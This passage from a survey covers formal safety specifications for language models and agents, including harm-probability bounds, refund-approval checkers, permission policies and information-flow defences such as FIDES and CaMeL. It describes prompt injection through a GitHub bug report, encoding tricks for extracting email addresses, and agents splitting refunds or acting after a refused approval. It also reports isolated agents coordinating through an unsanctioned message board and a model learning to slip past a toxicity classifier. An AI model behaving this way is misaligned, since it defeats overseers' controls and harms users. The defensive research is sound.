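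Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt safe if the model passes with at least 90% probability, and risky otherwise. In the example, BEAVER can already classify the prompt as risky. They ran it on five models with 4 to 70 billion weights, using 300 prompts for each of three tasks. Processing a prompt took about two minutes.

One task tested whether models reveal email addresses from a public collection of leaked company emails. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the hostile prompts in the chosen distribution were risky for every model. Another task tested for toxic language. Qwen3-4B was safe on 142 prompts, risky on 54 and undecided on 104, while the older Qwen2.5-14B was safe on none and risky on 262.

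These are the closest results to a proof about a general-purpose model, since the result for each prompt doesn't depend on chance. They apply only to very short answers, of at most 16 tokens for the addresses and 32 for the other tasks, because the number of possible answers grows rapidly with length. The method also requires the model's internal probabilities, so it can't be used by people who can reach the model only through a company's service.

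Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, so every evaluation has to substitute a fixed test. For toxicity, they used another neural network, Detoxify. An answer fails if Detoxify gives it, or any beginning of it, a score of 0.5 or more. BEAVER proves how often Detoxify would give a failing score.

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, explicitly treat harm as a safety property: an answer with a harmful beginning is harmful whatever follows. Their program can therefore stop extending an answer once its beginning is harmful, and add the probability of that beginning to a lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer. In one experiment, they asked Llama 3.2 3B for software to break into a neighbour's Wi-Fi and counted an answer as harmful if it contained any of three program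 names. The highest lower bound was about 4 in 100 million, while ordinary sampling with the same amount of computation gave an upper bound of 9 in 100. If both bounds are correct, the true rate could be anywhere between them.

The word list is a formal specification, but it measures harm poorly. Some of the answers it flagged told the user that such hacking is illegal and unethical before naming Scapy, a general tool for analysing networks. An answer that explained the break-in step by step without using any of the three names would have passed. The assumption that harm can't be undone is also doubtful for text, because a paragraph that opens like a fraudster's script may go on to teach readers how to recognise fraud.

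### Behaviour documents in ordinary language

The companies that build the largest models describe the intended behaviour in long documents, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. These are specifications in the everyday sense. They cover far more of what people care about than any formula above, but no program can decide with certainty whether an answer complies with them.

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) examined twelve leading models. To judge compliance, the researchers gave a language model the entire Model Spec, a question and a response, and had it choose between "compliant", "non-compliant" and "ambiguous". "Ambiguous" means that the document leaves it unclear whether the response is acceptable. Unlike a verifier's inconclusive result, this can mean that the question of compliance has no answer until OpenAI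 rewrites the passage.

*SpecEval* (2025) measured how consistently models follow the documents of the companies that made them. A judging model received one statement from a document at a time, with examples of good and bad answers, and decided whether a response complied. The companies' scores differed by nearly 20%. In the main comparison, each company's own model was the judge and might have favoured its own answers, but averaging over judges from three companies gave similar scores. The judges were models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the scores are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

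### Why "never give harmful help" has no formula

For a model $M$, a conversation $p$ and an answer $a$, the rule would be

$$\forall p,a.\;\; \mathrm{gives}(M,p,a)\;\Rightarrow\;\neg\,\mathrm{harmful}(p,a)$$

For a language model, the condition on the input is trivial because the rule applies to every conversation, but nobody has a formula for which outputs follow the rule. This differs from pedestrian detection, where the output was easy to check but nobody could write down the condition on the input.

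Specifying what a language model may say is difficult partly because a rule has to cover meaning, and the same instructions can appear in any wording, in any language, or as a poem. The filter for "Are you a robot?" shows how hard this is even for a single short question.

Whether an answer is safe also depends on its context. An explanation of how to open a lock without a key helps a burglar as much as a locked-out tenant. Wang and colleagues give the example of someone who asks about the history of a chemical process in several fairly innocent steps, then asks the model to combine its answers into instructions. A test that looks at one answer at a time can miss what the whole conversation provides.

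A more basic problem is that harm can depend on what happens after the conversation. Suppose two people ask in identical words where a certain woman works, and both get the same correct answer. One sends her flowers and the other stalks her. No function of the text can classify one conversation as harmful and the other as harmless, because the text is the same. One could define an answer as harmful if it makes harm too likely, but that would make the rule a closed-loop property. Proving it would require a model of who asks such questions and what they do next, just as the emergency-braking proof requires a model of brakes and roads.

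### Whether narrow rules are enough

One can reply that nobody needs to formalise harm as a whole. Engineers didn't formalise good driving either, and the safe following distance is still useful. A company could write many narrow rules that software can evaluate, and enforce each of them. In the email test in *BEAVER*, for example, an answer fails if it contains one of 3,294 listed addresses, and a filter that searches for those strings would reduce the failure rate to zero. The same approach works for passwords, customers' account numbers and any interest rate that differs from the bank's published table.

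A formal rule against outputting certain strings can prevent serious harm, such as the damage from a leaked password. It works best when the harm lies in an exact string and the user has no reason to get around the rule. A customer who asks about interest rates wants the correct figure in the usual format. Someone who wants an email address can ask the model to spell it backwards or replace the "@" with a word. The company can extend the rule to cover both tricks, and each extension is as formal as the original, but the user can always try another encoding.

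The comparison with driving is also limited. A safe following distance assumes a worst case, the hardest braking by the car in front, but no worst case is known for the ways of phrasing a secret. So even if a company proves that its filter blocks every listed address, it still has to test on a sample of attacks how often people extract the addresses in some other form.

A rule based on a classifier, such as requiring a Detoxify score below 0.5, covers more wordings. The rule is formal because every text gets a definite score, and software can enforce it on every answer. But the classifier learned from examples, so the rule relies on a second network's judgment of which texts are harmful, without a formal definition of harm. A model trained to satisfy the classifier may also learn to write harmful text that scores below the threshold.

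## Can the actions of a language-model agent be formally specified?

An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as programs that send email, query a database or issue refunds. The model only writes calls, each containing a tool's name and arguments, and ordinary software determines whether to run each one. The software then adds the result to the conversation and runs the model again, repeating this until the model gives a final answer.

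This makes actions much easier to specify than text. A model can word a threat in countless ways, but it can issue a refund only through a call such as `refund(order=17, amount=250)`. Each call uses a function name from a fixed list, each argument has a type, and the calls arrive in a definite order. A checker between the model and the tools can therefore determine exactly whether the calls follow a rule, much as Google's local control systems check cooling settings.

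An agent's action is harder to specify formally when one of its arguments is free text. A rule can limit who receives an email, but defining whether the email's wording is harmful is as hard as it is for a chatbot's answer. The same difficulty arises with a tool that runs any program the model writes.

### A refund rule, step by step

Suppose a shop's support agent must follow the rule "no refund above 100 dollars without a prior approval". With $o$ for the order, $x$ for the amount and $\mathbf{O}$ for "at some earlier moment", the rule is

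$$\mathbf{G}\,[\,\mathrm{refund}(o,x)\wedge x>100\;\Rightarrow\;\mathbf{O}\,\mathrm{approved}(o,x)\,]$$

This is a safety property, and the checker can enforce it by keeping a list of approvals.

| Step | Event | Approvals on record | What the checker does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent tries to refund $60 on order 17 | None | Allows it, since 60 is below the limit |
| 2 | Agent tries to refund $250 on order 17 | None | Blocks it |
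| 3 | Agent asks the manager to approve $250 on order 17 | None | Allows the request, but records no approval |
| 4 | Manager approves | $250 on order 17 | Records the approval |
| 5 | Agent tries to refund $250 on order 18 | $250 on order 17 | Blocks it, since the approval is for another order |
| 6 | Agent tries to refund $250 on order 17 | $250 on order 17 | Allows it |
| 7 | Agent tries the same refund again | $250 on order 17 | Allows it |

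In step 7 the shop pays twice even though the checker works correctly, because the formula doesn't limit each approval to one refund. The agent could also avoid the rule by splitting a $250 refund into refunds of $100, $100 and $50. The shop can fix both gaps by deleting each approval after use and applying the limit to the total refunded on an order. Both corrections can be specified just as formally as the original rule, but someone has to think of them.

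The difference between steps 3 and 4 is easy to miss. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar rule for an agent that handles security alerts. The rule is meant to require human approval before the agent disconnects a computer from the network, but the formula only checks that the agent has called the tool that *requests* approval. If the security team refuses, the agent can still disconnect the computer without violating the formula, unless the tool halts the plan.

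*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) uses a database language called Datalog to deny any protected call that has no approval. Its checker records which earlier events could have influenced each call, so a rule can also require that the approval belong to the current session.

A checker that can only block calls can't enforce every formal requirement. For example, "Every ticket the agent opens is eventually resolved or escalated" is not a safety property, and blocking a call can't close a ticket. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore have the agent write its whole plan as a short program before it acts. Their software turns the program into a finite set of states and searches for a path on which a ticket stays open. If it finds such a path, it returns it to the model as a counterexample and prompts it for a better plan. The software caught all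 seven unsafe plans that the researchers wrote as tests, each of which broke one rule.

### Permission rules outside the model

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) defines a small language for rules, each with a trigger, a condition and a response. In a rule for bank transfers, the trigger is the transfer call, the condition is that the recipient is not a verified family member, and the response is to ask the user. A rule can also stop the agent, run a fixed action, or have a language model reconsider, though the last option again relies on a model's judgement.

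The guarantee is that no call meeting the condition goes ahead without the response. It assumes that the code for the condition is correct and that every action passes through the checker. The second assumption needs its own evidence, because requiring a boundary does not verify that it holds. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the evaluation organisation METR, describes supposedly isolated agents that coordinated through an unsanctioned message board.

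Wang, Poskitt and Sun tested hand-written rules on an agent they had instructed to write risky programs. The agent tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333, or 79%. The researchers report a rate of over 90%, which seems to exclude two categories whose programs turned out not to contain the flaw in question. People who inspected the flagged programs judged 58 harmless and let them run.

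In a benchmark of household tasks for robots, the agent carried out up to 79% of the dangerous instructions in some categories when it ran without rules. With AgentSpec's rules it carried out none, while its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. One rule, for example, stops it from pouring liquid onto anything that is not on a list of things that may get wet. The researchers wrote the rules from the benchmark's own descriptions of the dangers, so the result is weak evidence of how the agent would handle hazards that nobody has listed. AgentSpec is a research system, and its developers don't name anyone who uses it in normal operation.

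Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a comparable check. It made policies for agents generally available on 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). A gateway intercepts each call before the tool runs and compares it with formal permission rules written in Cedar, an open-source policy language. The rules are separate from the agent's code, so a customer's security team can change them without changing the agent.

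The gateway evaluates each request against the policies, so it can easily enforce a limit of $100. A requirement for prior approval is harder to enforce, because evidence of the approval has to reach the gateway with the request. If the agent fills in a field called "approved", the gateway only checks what the model wrote, so the evidence has to come from a system the model can't alter. AWS already does this for identity. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory now supports fine-grained access control* (2026) describes policies that limit users to their own stored data, based on the identity in a cryptographically signed login token.

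AWS appears not to have published how many legitimate tasks its policies block, and the number would depend on the customer's rules. *Bounded Agents* (2026) measured this for a research system on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks with planted attacks. Task success fell by 13.9 percentage points under strict rules and by 8.6 points in an interactive version. In 14 cases, the attack used the same type of action as the user's task. For example, if the user and the attacker both want the agent to change a scheduled payment, permission to change scheduled payments covers both requests.

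### Rules about where information came from

An attacker can also combine actions that are each permitted. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an agent that reads bug reports on the code-sharing site GitHub and is allowed to read project files and post comments. An attacker files a bug report that ends with an instruction to read a file of secret keys and post its contents as a comment. This attack, called prompt injection, works if the model obeys text it should only read.

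One defence is to look for suspicious text. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) announced checks of this kind, but a detector can miss a new wording. Information-flow control labels each piece of data by its origin and by who may read it, then uses those labels, rather than the wording, to restrict what the agent can do with the data.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built a system of this kind at Microsoft, called FIDES. When an agent combines two pieces of data $x$ and $y$, the result is trusted only if both were, and its permitted readers are

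$$R(xy)=R(x)\cap R(y)$$

Before each call, FIDES can then check two rules. With $K$ for the people who will receive the data, they are

$$\text{consequential call } c\Rightarrow\mathrm{trusted}(c)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{send } x \text{ to } K\Rightarrow K\subseteq R(x)$$

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example without an attacker. Alex asks an agent to deal with the unanswered emails in his inbox. Priya has sent him the quarterly sales figures, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see them yet, has asked about them. Once the agent has read both emails, the permitted readers of anything it writes are {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so it can't send Marco a reply without asking Alex. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the agent could send the reply without asking.

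Labels like these soon stop an ordinary agent from working, because everything it does after reading one stranger's email counts as untrusted. FIDES therefore stores untrusted text in a variable and shows the model that plans the task only the variable's name. That model can forward three emails to a colleague without reading them. If the plan depends on what the emails contain, a second model without tools reads them and can return a single yes or no, for example on whether someone wants a meeting. A malicious email can make that answer false, but it can't use a yes or no to pass instructions to the planning model.

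CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, separates the two models more strictly. As Nikolaou and colleagues explain, the planning model receives only the user's request and writes the entire plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model extracts values from untrusted text. An interpreter runs the program, tracks the labels and checks a policy before each call. An injected instruction can't add a step to the program, but it can replace Bob's email address with the attacker's, so CaMeL also needs policies about values, such as requiring the recipient to come from a trusted source.

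### What the information-flow guarantees leave out

Costa and colleagues prove explicit secrecy, which means that confidential data never flows directly to a destination its label forbids. Someone who can see which tools the agent uses may still infer something about the data. The proof assumes that the labels, the user's request and the tool descriptions are correct. A malicious email can still spoil a summary of the inbox, because the summary is supposed to depend on the emails in it.

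CaMeL has no comparable theorem, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) shows how a program can leak a secret despite CaMeL's labels. In the example, two public variables, `tmp` and `rich`, start as true. If the user's bank balance is high, the program sets `tmp` to false. If `tmp` is still true, it sets `rich` to false. It then sends an email if `rich` is true. When the balance is high, the program skips the line that changes `rich`, so CaMeL never marks `rich` as secret, and the email reveals that the balance is high. An attacker would have to get the planning model to write this program, which is difficult because that model never reads untrusted text, but a guarantee should not depend on that difficulty.

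*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty to Python's flexible types and error handling, which make programs hard to analyse. Garby and colleagues designed a small language for agents instead. They used the proof checker Lean to prove that labels in any program in this language track information correctly, except for what an observer can learn from whether the program finishes. The proof covers the interpreter that actually calls the language model. In tests on AgentDojo's banking tasks, the attack still succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns whether the checks enforce a policy, not whether the policy forbids every harmful action.

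### How many tasks the rules prevent

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and one type of attack, in which the attacker knows the agent's tools. Without checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. None succeeded with checks, after the researchers removed cases that the benchmark had misjudged. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

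| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

An ordinary agent completes fewer tasks when the checks are added. FIDES recovers much of this loss, but in banking and chat it still completes only about half as many tasks as an agent without checks. Some of the remaining loss is intentional, because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules should prevent when the file is untrusted. Other failures happen because the model confuses its variables, and better models do this less often. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, up from 41%.

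Results for CaMeL vary even more. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. In Nikolaou and colleagues' experiment, it completed 49 of 97 and blocked at least 17 tasks even though there was no attack. The two groups adapted CaMeL differently and may have used different models. Garby and colleagues found that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved its success rate on the banking tasks.

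An agent completes more tasks if it can recover after a call is blocked. When *APPA* (2026) blocks a call, it suggests a permitted alternative. On a deliberately difficult test, it completed 69–77% of tasks without a successful attack, compared with 36–45% for one configuration of FIDES. Palumbo and colleagues report that their more detailed rules stop about as many attacks as information-flow control and let the agent complete substantially more tasks.

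Information-flow rules are available to try but are not yet a standard part of deployed agents. Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, in May 2026 but labels it experimental. GitHub Copilot's command-line version supports information-flow rules for only some tools, and only if the user turns them on. CaMeL's code is public, but no product is reported to use it.

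### Policy code proved before use

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, a Google project, use a verifier on the rule's code before the agent runs. A customer describes the rule in prose. A language model turns it into a Python function $p$, together with conditions on the function's inputs, $C_{\text{pre}}$, and on its result, $C_{\text{post}}$. After resolving ambiguities and running tests, the system asks a verifier called Nagini to prove

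$$\{C_{\text{pre}}\}\;p\;\{C_{\text{post}}\}$$

This means that whenever $p$ starts with $C_{\text{pre}}$ true, it finishes with $C_{\text{post}}$ true. For the refund rule, $p$ could take an amount and a yes-or-no value for "approved", and $C_{\text{post}}$ would be

$$\text{result}=\text{allow}\;\Rightarrow\;(\text{amount}\le 100\;\vee\;\text{approved})$$

If the proof fails, the verifier's error message goes back to the language model, which revises the code or the conditions.

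The proof covers every amount, but it doesn't establish that the inputs are true. In VeriGuard's experiments, a language model reads the agent's messages and fills in the function's arguments. If a customer writes "your manager already approved this", the model might set "approved" to true, and the proved function would allow the refund, as specified. A language model also writes $C_{\text{post}}$, so the same misunderstanding can end up in both the code and the condition meant to catch it. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the user has to check the conditions by hand.

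The VeriGuard researchers tested four models on Agent Security Bench, a collection of simulated tasks and attacks. Without a defence, between 50% and 64% of attacks succeeded on average, depending on the model, and with VeriGuard none did. Having a language model judge each action directly, with no code or proof, also stopped every attack. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

| Model | No attack, no defence | Under attack, model as judge | Under attack, VeriGuard |
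|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.7 | 40.2 | 63.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.5 | 51.5 | 67.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 70.1 | 44.6 | 57.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.8 | 68.3 | 85.1 |

Agents clearly complete more tasks with VeriGuard than with the judge, though with three of the models VeriGuard still lowers task completion by 9 to 15 percentage points. But the experiment doesn't show that the proof improved security, because when the researchers added VeriGuard's steps one at a time, the attack success rate reached zero before they added formal verification. A proof might still catch a rare error that a few hundred attacks don't trigger.

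VeriGuard's results depend heavily on how it responds to a violation. Ending the whole task stopped all attacks but left every task unfinished. Telling the agent about the violation and asking for a new plan, without blocking anything, let 11.9% of attacks through. Blocking the offending tool call and also asking for a new plan gave the best results. Miculicich and colleagues report only benchmark experiments, so VeriGuard is a research prototype.

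### Who writes the rules, and what goes wrong

AWS customers write the rules themselves, either in Cedar or in prose that AWS software converts to Cedar. For information-flow control, tool providers usually supply the labels. GitHub's tools, for example, mark content from public projects as untrusted and content from private projects as trusted. This default is sensible, but it fails if an attacker takes over a colleague's account. Microsoft's Agent Framework treats unlabelled tools as trusted and public, so one forgotten label creates a security gap without warning. Microsoft is asking developers whether it should reverse this default.

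When a call breaks a rule, Microsoft's software can prompt the user to approve the call. The guarantee then depends on the user's attention. Costa and colleagues warn that frequent requests lead to "confirmation fatigue", in which people approve without reading.

Having a language model write the rules saves work but introduces errors. Wang, Poskitt and Sun used o1 to write AgentSpec rules for household robots. About 96% of the tasks that the rules blocked were dangerous, but the rules caught only 71% of the dangerous tasks. One rule failed to block putting a kettle full of wine on a stove. Another, meant to prevent harmful pouring, blocked all pouring, including watering plants.

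The rules o1 wrote for programs caught 87% of the risky cases, but some protected only the system files in its examples and ignored similar ones. Its rules for cars prevented five of eight traffic violations, but one applied a bad-weather speed limit only in the fast lane, and another made the car stop suddenly for any obstacle within five metres. These faulty rules are precise, so a checker would still enforce them. A mistranslated staff handbook causes the same problem in Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks. Models newer than o1 probably make fewer such mistakes, but customers still have to read or test a rule to find them.

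Nikolaou and colleagues reduce the risk by restricting the model to filling in one of ten templates, such as "$b$ is allowed only after $a$", which ordinary code then translates into logic. This excludes malformed rules, but the model can still pick the wrong template. For example, when a user asks the agent to change a password if anything looks suspicious, the rule must allow the change without requiring it.

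Experts make this kind of mistake too. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven rules for the security agent. One requires every plan to isolate a computer, although the agent is also supposed to close false alarms. A plan that handles both cases correctly would break the rule.

### From rules about calls to proofs about consequences

Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose guarantees about what an AI system does to the world. Their approach has three components. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification within the model. The verifier may also prove a limit on the probability of failure. For a system $A$, a world model $W$ and a specification $\varphi$, that guarantee is

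$$\Pr_W[\,A\text{ violates }\varphi\,]\le\varepsilon$$

The vancomycin controller is a small example in which the world model is the equation for how the body absorbs the drug, the specification is the toxic limit, and the verifier is Marabou and Rocq together. For the shop's agent, a specification might be that fraudulent refunds never exceed $1,000 a day. Unlike the rule about approvals, this limit requires a world model, which must cover who asks for refunds and how often managers approve false claims.

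The world model is probably the proposal's weakest point. A valid proof about an inaccurate model may not hold for the real system, for example when a patient's kidneys work more slowly than the equation assumes. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that the model needs only enough detail for the particular specification, and that it should overestimate the possible effects where feasible. The verifier can also use several models, or a probability distribution over them, when nobody knows which is right.

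This answer works well for a drug or a cooling plant, where a few quantities matter and have known limits, but it is less convincing for an agent that writes to strangers. A cautious model would have to include every possible reaction to an email, so the verifier could prove hardly any email safe. If the model were less cautious, someone would again have to predict how people behave.

Nobody has a formula for harm, so the specification has the same problem that "never give harmful help" had for chatbots. The proposal allows for several specifications or a distribution over them, which helps if people disagree about known harms, but not if all the specifications omit a harm. One can also restrict the guarantee to a narrow, clearly defined harm, but then it no longer covers all of a general-purpose agent's behaviour.

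A more practical objection is that such proofs take too much expert work. This objection has become weaker because AI systems can increasingly do that work. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) had planned to fund a team to develop the machine learning that the approach needs, through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple led at first. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) explained that it had stopped the selection because it would probably have chosen none of the applicants, and because it expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive soon without its funding. However, faster proof-writing doesn't make a world model more accurate.

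ARIA then moved its effort to the programme's other main part, the tools for writing and checking specifications, which it wants to turn into open infrastructure. Nora Ammann now directs the programme and has published a revised thesis for it (Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*). The first applications will probably be in cybersecurity and microelectronics. The approach suits these fields because people designed the programming languages and circuits that the world model has to describe.

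According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, eight new projects will share £22 million to test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in real use. The targets include code on millions of Android devices and systems for containing AI agents. For an agent, such a proof could show that every call passes through the checker, without requiring a model of the people the agent deals with.
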